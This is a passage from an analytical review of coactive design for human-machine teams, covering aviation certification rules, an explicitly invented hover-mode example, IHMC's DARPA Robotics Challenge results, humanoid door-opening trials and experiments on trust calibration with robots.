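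The rules go further than OPD in other respects. Section 25.1309 limits how often dangerous failures may occur, which OPD does not. The rules also apply even to relationships that the designers did not consider, whereas coactive design requires enough OPD to support the relationships they chose. A complete table therefore does not prove that an aircraft complies with the rules.

The Part 23 rules for smaller aircraft have a similar overlap. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, examined the requirements that mention a pilot or flight crew, or imply that one is on board. About 41% of them concern information passing between people and aircraft. They interpret these requirements as meant to give everyone involved in a flight, wherever they are, the information they need for their duties (observability)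 and enough influence over the aircraft to carry them out (directability). Most of the contributors work for companies that build highly automated aircraft and would benefit if the existing rules were sufficient, but their reading is a natural one.

### EASA's guidance on human-AI teams

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI but had not adopted them by September 2026. It places AI that assists people at Level 1, AI that works with them as a team at Level 2, and advanced automation at Level 3. Its first formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal offers guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics in line with the European Union's AI Act.

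The public consultation closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, which is to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. In June the agency released a new version of its concept paper, the guidance that preceded the rules. The new version extends to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent.

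A manufacturer with a human-AI team in the cockpit therefore has a draft to work from, but no settled European rule. Because the draft treats AI assurance and human factors in one framework, it could accommodate a record of both the machine and its relationship with the crew. The levels may be hard to apply, for the reason Jamieson and Skraaning gave about autopilots. One product can belong to several levels during a single flight if it advises on a route, shares the flying and handles an engine fault alone.

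### An illustration: an automated hover mode

Electric aircraft that take off vertically can be hard to control as they switch from wing lift to rotor lift. Neogi and colleagues describe an automated hover mode as a proposed solution. It might engage automatically below a certain ground speed, command a rate of deceleration, or stop the aircraft over a chosen point. Some versions could leave the pilot less aware of what is happening and less able to intervene.

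The following example is only an illustration. Its ratings and figures are invented, and no manufacturer or authority has used it. Suppose that an aircraft with one pilot on board approaches a rooftop pad. Below a groundspeed of 20 knots, the software takes over, slows the aircraft to a hover above the pad and then lands it. The designers fill in two rows of an interdependence table:

| Required capacity | Software performs | Pilot supports | Pilot performs | Software supports |
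|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the aircraft as it slows | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Judge whether the pad is clear | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

In the first row, the pilot is orange for controlling the aircraft at this stage, which means the pilot can't do it without the software. Having the pilot take over would therefore be a poor response to a failure of the hover mode. The software has to be reliable enough by itself, and the designers have to show this through the kind of failure analysis that 25.1309 requires.

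In the second row, help from the pilot could prevent some failures. The software might miss a dark cable on a dark roof, and the pilot might miss a person walking in from the side. This relationship is optional under the method, but the designers decide to require it because a mistake could kill someone. Since the pilot can't fly the aircraft by hand, the designers provide a button that makes the software stop the landing and climb away.

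| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A live picture of the pad, with the landing point marked | Place obstructions on the pad and record when pilots notice them |
| Predictability | A signal five seconds before the mode engages | Vary the wind and ask pilots when they expect the mode to engage |
| Directability | A climb-away button that works until touchdown | Press it at each height and measure how far the aircraft sinks |

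The predictability test would probably expose a problem. The mode engages at a groundspeed of 20 knots, which in still air is also the airspeed. In a 30-knot headwind, the aircraft reaches that groundspeed at an airspeed of 50 knots, so a pilot who watches the airspeed would be surprised by how early the mode engages. The designers could display the groundspeed more prominently or choose a different trigger.

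Coactive design also requires designers to consider what the software can observe about the pilot. A pilot who doesn't press the button may have checked the pad and found it clear, or may be looking at something else. The software could prompt the pilot to confirm and climb away if no answer comes. Fong's robot proceeded without an answer, which was reasonable for a slow machine on the ground but would be a bad default here.

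The designers then test the whole arrangement in a simulator. They recruit 60 pilots with the same experience as future customers. Each pilot makes several approaches, including one with an unexpected obstruction that the software has missed. Using 60 pilots is better than testing one pilot 60 times, because a pilot who has had one surprise will look for the next. If all 60 climb away in time, the designers can rule out a failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trial must also include clear pads, because otherwise a pilot who always pressed the button would get a perfect score.

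The result supports the modest certification claim that, in the lighting and wind the trial covered, a pilot with the specified training will detect an obstruction the software has missed, and climb away in time, on at least 95% of such approaches. In a hazard assessment under ARP4761A, this claim would replace the unsupported assumption that "the pilot aborts the landing". To claim 99%, an analyst would need about 300 successes without a miss. The designers also need separate evidence of how often the software misses obstructions.

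### Whether an authority can certify a team

A type certificate covers the aircraft and its systems. Cook and colleagues stress that pilots need separate certification and that operators need approval for the way they fly. A record about the whole team has no obvious recipient in this arrangement, and a manufacturer could reasonably ask why it should prove anything about pilots it doesn't employ.

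Part of the answer is that 25.1302 already brings the crew into the approval of the design. The separate approvals are also connected. A type certificate can include limitations, such as requiring a remotely piloted aircraft to use a control station of a certain standard, and evidence from it can support the operator's approval. In the hover example, the design authority could examine the display and the button, and the other approvals could require the training that the 60 pilots received.

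This works as long as nobody changes one part without checking the others. If an airline doubled the number of aircraft each remote pilot supervised, the aircraft and the pilots' licences would stay the same, but the evidence about response times might no longer apply. IDA's proposal to license the operators and machines together, under a stated way of operating, addresses this problem more directly. It would need an authority with power over both equipment and staffing.

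### When people hide the machine's weaknesses

A person who reliably catches a machine's errors can make a poor machine look acceptable. Suppose one hover mode misses an obstruction on one approach in 1,000, and its pilots fail to catch 1% of those misses. Another misses one in 100, but its pilots fail to catch only 0.1%. Both teams have one dangerous landing in 100,000. When the pilots are tired and fail to catch 10%, the first team has one dangerous landing in 10,000 and the second has one in 1,000.

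Aviation depends heavily on people in this role. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible disaster. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. Pilots can evidently handle problems that designers didn't foresee. But the study selected incidents in which pilots had succeeded, so its figures can't show how often pilots fail, and it would be unwise to use them as a success rate in a safety assessment.

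Software can hide a weakness in the same way. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's equipment for broadcasting its position. The developers built a check for misaligned data into a routine that repaired the misalignment. They set no standard for the routine and didn't monitor it in testing, so they didn't know how often the data was misaligned or how long the repair took.

Coactive design helps with this problem because the table has a separate rating for what the performer can do alone. Designers could also report two figures for every yellow pair, one for the machine by itself and one for the team, and log each time a person steps in. Frequent successful corrections would then count as evidence about the machine as well as evidence of the crew's skill.

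Giving up on human monitoring would be a mistake. The old claim that people are bad monitors comes from a report associated with the psychologist Paul Fitts, and Neogi and colleagues point out that the claim concerned passive monitoring. A pilot who has to mark the landing point and confirm that the pad is clear has a more active task than someone watching a screen for a light to come on.

### When authority and responsibility are separate

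In the hover mode, the software has the authority to slow the aircraft, but the pilot is responsible for the landing. This is an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party is allowed to perform an activity and another has to answer for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor the party with authority, which adds work that the automation was supposed to remove. Military aircraft raise the same problem. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) notes that current certification standards rely on a human with overall responsibility for the aircraft.

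An interdependence table has no column for who is responsible for the result, but designers could easily add one. Wherever the responsible person isn't the performer, the designers would then have to show that this person can see a problem coming and act in time. In the hover mode, the picture and the climb-away button give the pilot a fair chance of avoiding obstructions, but they don't help if the software loses control of the aircraft, so it makes little sense to hold the pilot responsible for that failure.

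The monitoring load also grows with the number of functions. If a pilot is responsible for 12 automated functions and each needs a two-second glance every 20 seconds, the pilot would need to spend 24 seconds looking in every 20-second period. Certifiers would therefore need a separate test of the full workload.

A design method cannot determine who should be legally responsible. A manufacturer could use a coactive record to shift blame by arguing that the pilot had a picture to check and a button to press. An authority can guard against this by asking for trial results instead of a list of features. If a quarter of competent pilots miss the obstruction, the manufacturer has a design problem, regardless of the pilot's duties in the flight manual.

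### What team design can't show about learned components

Suppose the hover mode finds obstructions with a neural network trained on photographs of rooftops. The designers could meet every OPD requirement, and the network could still fail on wet roofs because none of the photographs showed one. Good interaction design gives the pilot a chance to catch the failure, but it is not evidence that the network is reliable. If the network continues to learn after approval, even good test results will go out of date.

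IDA's proposal doesn't rely on coactive design for this. Tate and colleagues combine it with mathematical proofs about the software, monitors that run during operation, and periodic recertification of systems that learn. Tate adds that testers should find out why a machine fails as well as whether it does. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, to recognise it as a tree, or to understand that trees are impassable. It may also have planned badly, or chosen the tree as the least bad option. Knowing the reason helps testers judge what the vehicle will do in untested places.

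The coactive table can still guide this work, since learned components in rows with no useful supporter should get the most demanding tests. But the table's colours are too vague to serve as test requirements. In the same IDA volume, Tate and colleagues give an example for a driverless lorry in which the component that detects stop signs must succeed more than 99.999% of the time at a range of 50 metres, because the components that locate the sign and decide to stop depend on it. Designers could add figures like these to the rows of an interdependence table, replacing judgements such as "the software can usually tell whether the pad is clear" with requirements that can be tested.

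## Evidence from robot competitions and engineering projects

The most detailed measurements of a system built with coactive design come from a robot competition. In 2013 DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a longer contest to develop robots that could help after disasters. Johnson and colleagues competed as part of IHMC's team, based their whole system on coactive design, and reported the results in their 2014 article.

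### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The competition took place entirely in software. Each team controlled a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. The robot had three tasks: crossing mud, hills and debris; picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning a valve; and getting into a vehicle, driving it along a road with obstacles and getting out. Teams had five runs at each task, with up to 30 minutes per run, spread over 56 hours. DARPA changed details such as the position of objects and the resistance of the mud from run to run, without telling anyone in advance.

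DARPA also delayed every team's connection by at least 500 milliseconds and limited how much data they could send. It wanted the data limits to push teams towards autonomous robots. IHMC decided to put its effort into the human-machine team instead and accept the penalty for using more data.

Out of 126 initial entrants, 26 teams from eight countries qualified. IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points.

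| Rank | Team | Points | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IHMC | 52 | 12 |
| 2 | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 |
| 4 | TRACLabs | 30 | 19 |
| 5 | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and partners | 29 | 22 |
| 9 | Case Western University | 23 | 29 |

The penalty was small, and IHMC still had the fourth-best bandwidth score of the nine teams in the published results. It led the second-place team by 13 points, while only 12 points separated second place from sixth, so luck in a run or two is unlikely to explain its lead.

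### The hose task

Johnson and colleagues explain their design through one part of the second task, picking up the hose. Their interdependence analysis table had two alternatives, with either the robot or the operator as performer. These are the rows that had the most influence on the design, in words instead of colours:

| Required capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
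| Take the steps | Able | Can hardly help, because of the delay | Worked on the walking algorithm |
| Recognise the hose | Unable | Finds it easy | Let the operator mark it |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Supported both, with help in each direction |
| Check the grip | Unable | Able, with the right view | Built a view that could move around the robot |

The second row saved the team some of its nine months of preparation. The team decided not to write software to recognise hoses because it judged that such software would never be as reliable as a person looking at the picture.

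The robot still needed the hose's location before it could walk up to it, so the team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag into place on the video or on a 3D model of the scene. The robot planned its footsteps from the virtual hose's position. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operators used these virtual objects in all five hose runs and made 34 adjustments after first placing them.

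Operators needed a different view to check the grip, because the robot's hand hid the hose from its head camera. The left side of the screen showed live video, and the right side showed the 3D model, which operators could view from any angle. They changed the angle an average of 34 times in the hose runs and gave 87% of their commands through the right side.

Operators gave 99% of the robot's arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the real one couldn't reach the position. For the other 1%, they set the joints one at a time, an awkward method that the team had kept as an alternative. Without that method, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

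The 1% figure is the most useful of these counts because it belongs to a control that saved three runs. An engineer who judged the controls by how often people used them would have removed it. The other counts show that operators liked the features, but a popular feature may only be convenient. A table that lists every workable way to do a job gives the engineer a reason to keep the rarely used control, although a cautious engineer might have kept it without the table.

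### Three versions of a script

For the hose task, the team's engineers recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script, a fixed sequence of actions that the robot could play back. The script failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grip, and automating the sequence had removed the operator's chance to check it.

In the second version, the operator played the script one step at a time and saw a preview of each action. This restored observability and predictability. The operator could now see that the hand was about to miss, but could only abort and write a new script. The third version added directability, so the operator could change the next action, repeat it or skip it.

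The team used the third version in the competition and ran an average of ten scripts in each hose run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In a typical run, operators paused nine times to check what the robot was doing and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight by trying again, adjusting something or using another approach.

The system did well despite its fairly unreliable parts because a person could get it going again after a failure. If one failure ended the run, a run of ten scripts that each had an 84% chance of working would succeed roughly 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰), assuming that failures are independent.

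This sequence of versions is the closest the competition comes to a before-and-after comparison, since the same team changed one part of the same system. The comparison would be stronger with numbers for the earlier versions, which Johnson and colleagues describe only as having "many frustrating failures". The first version was also a poor example of automation, because it replayed its movements without checking the result. A script with a sensor to check the grip might have needed much less help.

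Flexibility also helped in the driving task. In one run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back away from a building. The automated method of selecting reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot in its seat, but the operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way.

### From simulation to the 2015 finals

The next phase, the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials, used real robots. According to Johnson, IHMC came second against 16 teams in late 2013. It came second again in the 2015 finals. In *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, a retrospective analysis of the whole contest, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) note that the team placed first or second in every phase. This consistency matters because success in a simulator often doesn't carry over to hardware. But the retrospective is the team's own account, and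 the three results aren't independent, since the same institute carried its people and lessons from one phase to the next.

Each robot in the finals had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight in time, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

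Accounts differ on how much IHMC's operator controlled the robot in the finals. The Robot Report describes a sliding scale of autonomy, in which the operator could take over when the robot seemed stuck. Duncan Calvert, who worked on the team, calls the same performance "scrupulous direct teleoperation" in his 2026 thesis, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. The descriptions are compatible if the operator was in charge nearly all the time, but then the finals are better evidence about a good remote-control interface than about an autonomous teammate.

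The interface let the operator anticipate the robot's movements. In *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*, John Carff, the main operator, said that some teams' software only let them tell the robot to move somewhere, while his first showed the path of a virtual arm so he could check for collisions. To get the robot out of the car, the team stepped through a prepared script and previewed each movement, because a fall could have ended its chances.

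DARPA made communication much worse in the finals, giving teams a slow link all the time and a fast one only in bursts. IHMC's operator still had to line up virtual objects with the scene by hand, and Calvert acknowledges in the thesis that relying on a person for this slowed runs down, because the operator had to wait through several blackouts. Leaving recognition to the operator had been an excellent choice in 2013, when the delay was half a second. It became a slow one when the pictures arrived in bursts, even though the operator was just as good at recognising things. A rating in the table is therefore valid only if its assumptions about the radio link hold.

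### Humanoid robots since 2023

IHMC has continued to use coactive design on its humanoid robots. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes software for teaching the robot Nadia a new task while it is switched on and standing in front of the job. An operator adds actions one by one, such as standing in a certain place or moving a hand to a certain position, tries each on the robot and adjusts it. The robot can then repeat the sequence by itself.

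They drew interdependence charts for two parts of this work, approaching a task and opening a door. The charts use the same four colours as the 2014 table but with different meanings, so a reader who knows that table could easily misread them. In these charts, green marks a part of the system that works well, and red marks a function that is missing or never works.

The charts showed specific gaps. When choosing where the robot should stand, the operator couldn't preview its whole body in that position or calculate what it could reach from there. The cells for both gaps were red. Another cell was orange because the operator couldn't tell in advance whether a hand movement would release the door latch. After a failure, the operator might walk over and push on the robot's hand to feel how much force the lever needed. By 2026 the software had at least partly filled the first gap with a preview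 mode, which an operator used to check that the robot's shoulders would clear a door frame.

An operator took 33 minutes to teach the robot Nadia to go through a push door, which it then did unaided in 35 seconds. Teaching Nadia to pick up a can of soup and put it down elsewhere took 38 minutes, and the robot repeated the task in 1 minute 46 seconds with the operator supervising each step. Calvert and colleagues report single timed runs and give no success rate. The robot relied on printed markers to locate the door handle and the can.

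Calvert's 2026 thesis reports on a later version of the software and several robots. He names coactive design as one of three theoretical foundations, along with affordance templates, which define a robot's movements relative to an object such as a handle, and behaviour trees, which organise actions and determine what happens when one fails. Observability, predictability and directability are three of the twenty qualities he wants from the software, and he considers them essential for operators to adapt a robot to new work.

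He extends directability to what the robot perceives. For example, when a robot reaches for a ball, its hand starts to block the view, and the software's estimate of the ball's position shifts away from the hand just when accuracy matters most. An operator who knows this can add an instruction to freeze the estimate shortly before the hand arrives. As with the hose in 2013, the operator's understanding makes up for a weakness in the robot's vision, but here the operator helps before the run starts.

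An assessor would have to examine different things when an operator stores help for a robot in advance instead of giving it live. The operator then has to anticipate unusual situations rather than notice them as they arise, and any mistake will repeat each time the robot does the task.

The door times have improved greatly over the years, though not steadily:

| Robot | Year | Door | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
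| Atlas | 2021 | Pull | 106 s |
| Nadia | 2024 | Push bar | 14 s |
| Nadia | 2024 | Pull handle | 27 s |
| Alex | 2026 | Push lever | 34 s |
| Alex | 2026 | Pull lever | 45 s |

Calvert notes that the comparison between Atlas and Nadia isn't controlled, because the robot changed along with the software. Alex had the newest software but was slower than Nadia, so the robot, its hands and the type of door evidently have a large effect on the time.

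Speed isn't unique to this approach either. The thesis cites DoorMan, a system trained in simulation, which went through doors in an average of 15.4 seconds. Calvert makes a stronger case that people can create and change behaviours quickly with his approach. One operator built a complete push-door behaviour for Alex in just under two hours, and adapting a laboratory door behaviour to a real break-room door took about as long. He estimates that such work would take 50 to 100 times longer with DoorMan, but he based this on its published training steps and didn't measure the time. The first pull-door behaviour on Alex took more than 11 hours of work, which is probably a better guide to the time needed to start on a new robot.

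### What the success rates cover

The thesis reports three series of trials, all without a failure. Alex approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times. A Unitree H1-2, a commercial humanoid, opened a door 32 times from a standing start.

None of these trials included walking through the door. Calvert excluded it because the walking controller was unreliable and a fall might have wrecked the robot. In a 2024 attempt at three doors in a row, Nadia got through two and fell after opening the third. The success rates therefore do not cover the part of the task that the team considered most likely to fail.

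The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 24% after 11 successes in 11 attempts, and about 9% after 32 in 32. Each series used one door in one session and ended before the robot failed. The thesis cites a four-legged robot with a learned controller that went all the way through a door in 38 of 40 attempts. Its success rate was lower, but the test was harder and more complete. However, that robot relied on external measurements of the door's position.

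Tests with deliberate interference show more about how a robot recovers. In one, a person pulled or held a door shut during Alex's first four attempts to open it. Alex opened it on the fifth, waited for the person to move out of the doorway and walked through, all in 65 seconds. Nobody had to take over, because the operator had built the retries and the wait into the behaviour beforehand. The designers expected this kind of interference, so the test doesn't show how the robot would cope with a surprise.

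A ball-sorting demonstration described in a thesis shows why an outside assessor would want the raw records. The abstract reports six balls in 42 seconds, but the detailed timeline runs to 45.2 seconds and shows the robot placing five balls, because a person took the sixth away as a test. The robot detected the failed pick and moved on. The discrepancy makes little difference to a demonstration, but someone would have to resolve it in a certification file.

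### Coactive design in systems engineering

Other projects have used the method to write requirements instead of building a robot. The clearest example is Tai's search-and-rescue thesis, which placed the interdependence table inside a standard development process. Tai calls the combination Coactive Systems Engineering Design (COSEED). Engineers who find a problem in later checks can revise the requirements, which Tai considers more realistic than fixing them at the start.

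Tai concludes that coactive design is an effective aid because it makes designers analyse the team's tasks early and in detail. For a search of a collapsed building, such an analysis might reveal that a rescuer needs to know which rooms a robot has skipped as well as which it has searched. Discovering this need during design would be easier than discovering it during a rescue. The case study covers only the design, so it does not test Tai's hope that human-machine teams will shorten rescues and reduce the risk to rescuers. Testing that would require a working team and a comparison with current practice.

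A similar exercise was done on a larger scale for a US Marine Corps project. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, a thesis sponsored by the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, Zach (2016) analysed a planned reconnaissance team of Marines, drones and ground robots. He filled in tables for each stage of a mission, from entering the orders to supervising the machines. For the mission plan, he compared teams of Marines alone, one type of machine alone, and several mixtures. He produced a detailed list of requirements and advised which capacities deserved the project's limited time and money.

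Zach left some difficult questions for later work, including how many Marines the team should have and which machines should have authority over others. The answers to both could change the ratings. For example, a Marine who supports one drone well may be a poor supporter for three.

The Marine Corps project examined coactive design because of the acclaim Johnson had earned in the DARPA competitions. That was a sensible way to find a promising method, but it means the project's interest isn't an independent endorsement. If IHMC won in 2013 for reasons unrelated to the method, the Marines picked it for the wrong reason. Zach's thesis does show that someone outside the original group could apply the table to a different problem, although he first had to adapt its layout and colours.

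### Why winning doesn't isolate the method

The 2013 result is the best evidence from competitions for coactive design because every team had the same simulated robot, tasks and minimum delay. Better hardware therefore can't explain IHMC's lead. But the teams could differ in everything else, including programming skill, operator practice, funding and walking software, and the data can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of coactive design.

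Walking ability is the most obvious rival explanation for the scores. Among the nine published teams, those that fell less generally scored higher. But IHMC and Worcester fell equally often and finished 13 points apart, so falls can't fully explain the scores. Falls also don't depend only on how well a robot walks, because an operator with a good view of the ground can steer a mediocre walker around hazards.

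The walking software may have been partly a product of the method, since the table led Johnson and colleagues to focus their effort there. But most engineers who build a walking robot would work hard on its balance even without a table. Johnson and colleagues accept that the same doubt applies to the interface features.

Rival teams also reached similar designs by other routes. Tony Stentz, whose Carnegie Mellon team came third in 2015, one place behind IHMC, told MIT Technology Review that the real advance was robots and people working together, each doing what it was good at. His description sounds closer to function allocation than to coactive design. The finals are therefore clearer evidence for close cooperation between operator and robot than for any particular way of designing it.

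Shared software may further blur the comparison between teams in 2015. According to the report that quoted Carff, DARPA thought so highly of IHMC's software after the 2013 trials that it asked that other teams be allowed to use it. A rival that used it would have benefited from coactive design without applying the method itself.

Li, Liu and colleagues studied what separated good performances from bad ones across the whole contest. They asked teams how much autonomy they had used and what had caused their errors, and checked videos of the events. This is better than studying only the winners, since a feature that winners and losers share can't explain who won. But it still depends on teams volunteering information and diagnosing their own mistakes.

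A fairer test of the method would give many comparable teams the same robot software and the same few weeks, and ask half of them, chosen at random, to use coactive design. The other teams would need an equally careful method, since otherwise the experiment would only compare planning with not planning. University robotics courses could run such a test in a simulator at modest cost. Without such a test, the competitions show that engineers can use coactive design under pressure to build systems that perform very well, but not how much the method contributes to that performance.

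### Competition scores and certification evidence

Even if the method had clearly caused the victory, a certifier would also object that competitions reward completed tasks, while certification is mostly about what goes wrong. IHMC's winning robot fell 12 times in at most seven and a half hours of operation, or at least 1.6 times an hour. A fall in a simulated disaster zone loses the team some time, but a machine of Atlas's size that fell as often beside a casualty would be a serious hazard.

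*5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that a joint team from Worcester and Carnegie Mellon, separate from the one that came third, scored 14 of 16 points over two days at the 2015 finals. It was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue by its crew. It finished outside the top three, but an authority worried about bystanders might well have preferred its robot to those that placed higher.

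A further problem is that IHMC's operators were specialists, and Carff had helped produce the software he was using. Calvert also describes his system as one for expert operators, of whom IHMC has trained a handful. Their results show what the system can do with highly skilled operators, but a certificate would have to cover its use by an ordinary firefighter with a week's training at the end of a night shift.

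## Evidence from experiments and interviews with operators

IHMC's operators were experts, but most participants in experiments are students who learn the task shortly before performing it. Experiments do let researchers change one feature of the machine at a time, which competition teams rarely do.

### More autonomy without more coordination

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, ran an experiment with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent move through nine rooms of coloured blocks and must work together to deliver blocks to a drop zone in a set order of colours. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The researchers programmed the agent never to make mistakes, so trusting it too much couldn't hurt anyone's score. The only message it sent was that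 it had finished a task.

Twenty-four students at Delft played the game once at each of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | The player's commands | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as "go to room" | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as "go to and enter room" | Nothing |
| 3 | "Find this colour" or "deliver this colour" | Which room to search |
| 4 | "Achieve the goal" | Everything |

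Johnson and colleagues expected a more autonomous agent to be less of a burden but also more opaque, meaning that players would find it harder to know what it was doing and what it would do next. They therefore predicted that teams would do best somewhere below level 4.

The predictions about burden and opacity were clearly right, but the one about performance is harder to judge. Completion times didn't differ significantly between levels (*p* = 0.20), probably because they varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while an error such as fetching the same colour twice might add 30. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 4 was not the fastest for 83% of players, but with four levels, the expected figure would be 75% even if the level made no difference. With 24 players, that is 20 people instead of 18, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time. *RT4T*, a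 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, still lists time among the measures on which performance rose and then fell, but the data don't support that.

The errors are better evidence. At level 4, the agent blocked the player from entering a room far more often than at any other level. This is unlikely to be just a side effect of letting the agent choose where to go, because it also chose which rooms to search at level 3. The other errors are less convincing. Players and agents wasted time holding blocks of the same colour almost only at level 4, but that was the only level at which the agent could choose its own block. Five of the ten lost blocks were also lost at level 4, but ten is a small sample.

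The players preferred level 3. Fifteen of the 24 thought their team had performed best at that level, and four chose level 4. One reason they gave was "automatic, but still have control". Another was that the level 3 agent was the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more.

The experiment didn't measure trust. It also had no agent that was both fully autonomous and good at coordinating, so it shows that neglecting coordination causes problems but not that better coordination would solve them. A fifth condition could have tested this with a level 4 agent that announced which room it was heading for and which block it had picked up. Players also lost the detailed commands as autonomy rose, which made the agent harder to direct as well as harder to observe, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

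The 2015 paper adds a small experiment on soft dependencies. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was information they could have finished without, such as where a colour was or who had just picked up a block. When the required order of colours became more complex, they talked more, and progress updates became the most common kind of message. This suggests that people put a lot of effort into soft dependencies, but Johnson and colleagues don't report whether the teams that shared more information did better.

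### Interdependence and trust in a simulated rescue

Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) directly tested Johnson and Bradshaw's claim that interdependence helps people calibrate their trust in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*. One of the researchers, Myrthe Tielman, also co-authored Interdependence and Trust Analysis.

Eighty participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, each worked with a virtual robot called RescueBot to search a simulated disaster area, clear obstacles and carry victims to safety. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of team. In independent teams, the person and the robot could each do everything alone. In complementary teams, only the robot could clear obstacles and only the person could carry victims. In optional teams, they could work alone or do a job together four times as fast. In required teams, they had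 to do everything together.

RescueBot gave advice about approaching rain three times. Its first and third warnings were right. The second time, it forecast light rain and advised the participant to carry on, but the rain was heavy and anyone who hadn't taken shelter lost points. RescueBot then displayed an apology. After each shower, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Team | Trust after correct advice | After wrong advice | After correct advice again | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
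|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

RescueBot's accuracy was 100% after the first warning, 50% after the second and 67% after the third. Trust fell and partly recovered in every group, but it ended significantly below its starting level only in the optional and required teams. Two correct warnings out of three would justify that drop. Trust also followed the robot's accuracy most closely in these teams, which supports Johnson and Bradshaw.

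The support is limited, though. A correlation can show that trust moved in the right direction, but not that it reached the right level, and Verhagen and colleagues don't test whether the four correlations differ significantly from each other. The robot's mistake was also about the weather, while the teams differed in how they moved rocks and victims. If trust concerns a particular party doing a particular thing, as Johnson and Bradshaw argue, carrying victims with a robot should teach people little about its forecasts. Verhagen and colleagues offer another explanation as a hypothesis for later experiments. They suggest that relying on a robot feels riskier when people have to work jointly with it, so people need more trust and learn more when the robot makes a mistake.

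Interdependence had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. The published averages imply that 60 of the 80 participants followed the wrong advice, including 18 of 20 in the required teams and 12 of 20 in the independent teams. This difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that joint work protected anyone from the error. Participants also had little reason to doubt the advice, since the only earlier forecast they had seen was correct. The experiment shows how people revised their opinion of a robot after a mistake, but not that interdependence helped them notice mistakes.

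An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people carried out two simulated rescues with a robot, one with low interdependence and one with high. When interdependence was high, they trusted the robot less, relied on it less, performed worse and reported a higher workload.

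But the researchers had created the high interdependence partly by making the robot less capable. It couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell some of the children apart. Participants may have trusted it less because it could do less, in which case their trust would be well calibrated. Designers therefore can't infer much from the amount of interdependence alone. They also need to know whether a person helps because the machine is weak or because the two can do the job faster together.

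### What a machine's messages teach people

The 2022 experiment also varied what the robot communicated. One version was silent, a second reported what it was doing, a third also explained why, and a fourth adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. People trusted all three communicating versions more than the silent one, and the experiment found no evidence that the messages added to their workload. People didn't trust the robot more when it explained its actions than when it only reported them.

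Verhagen and colleagues also tested how much people knew about the robot's behaviour. The average scores show an effect of working together as well as an effect of the messages:

| Robot | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Reported its actions | 42% | 59% |
| Reported and explained | 47% | 71% |
| Adapted its messages | 44% | 69% |

People who had to work closely with a silent robot knew more about it than people who worked separately from a robot that explained itself. This is some of the best evidence for Johnson and Bradshaw's premise that working together gives people experience of their partner. But people can know what a robot is doing without knowing when it will fail. Since the robot was equally capable whether or not it sent messages, the increase in trust doesn't show that people judged it more accurately.

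Researchers can address this by measuring reliance as well as trust. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people classified images with the help of two equally accurate programs, one of which had learned to assess when it could and couldn't do the task. The researchers predicted that people would trust this program more and be less likely to accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Trust did rise, but that alone doesn't show that people's trust was better calibrated.

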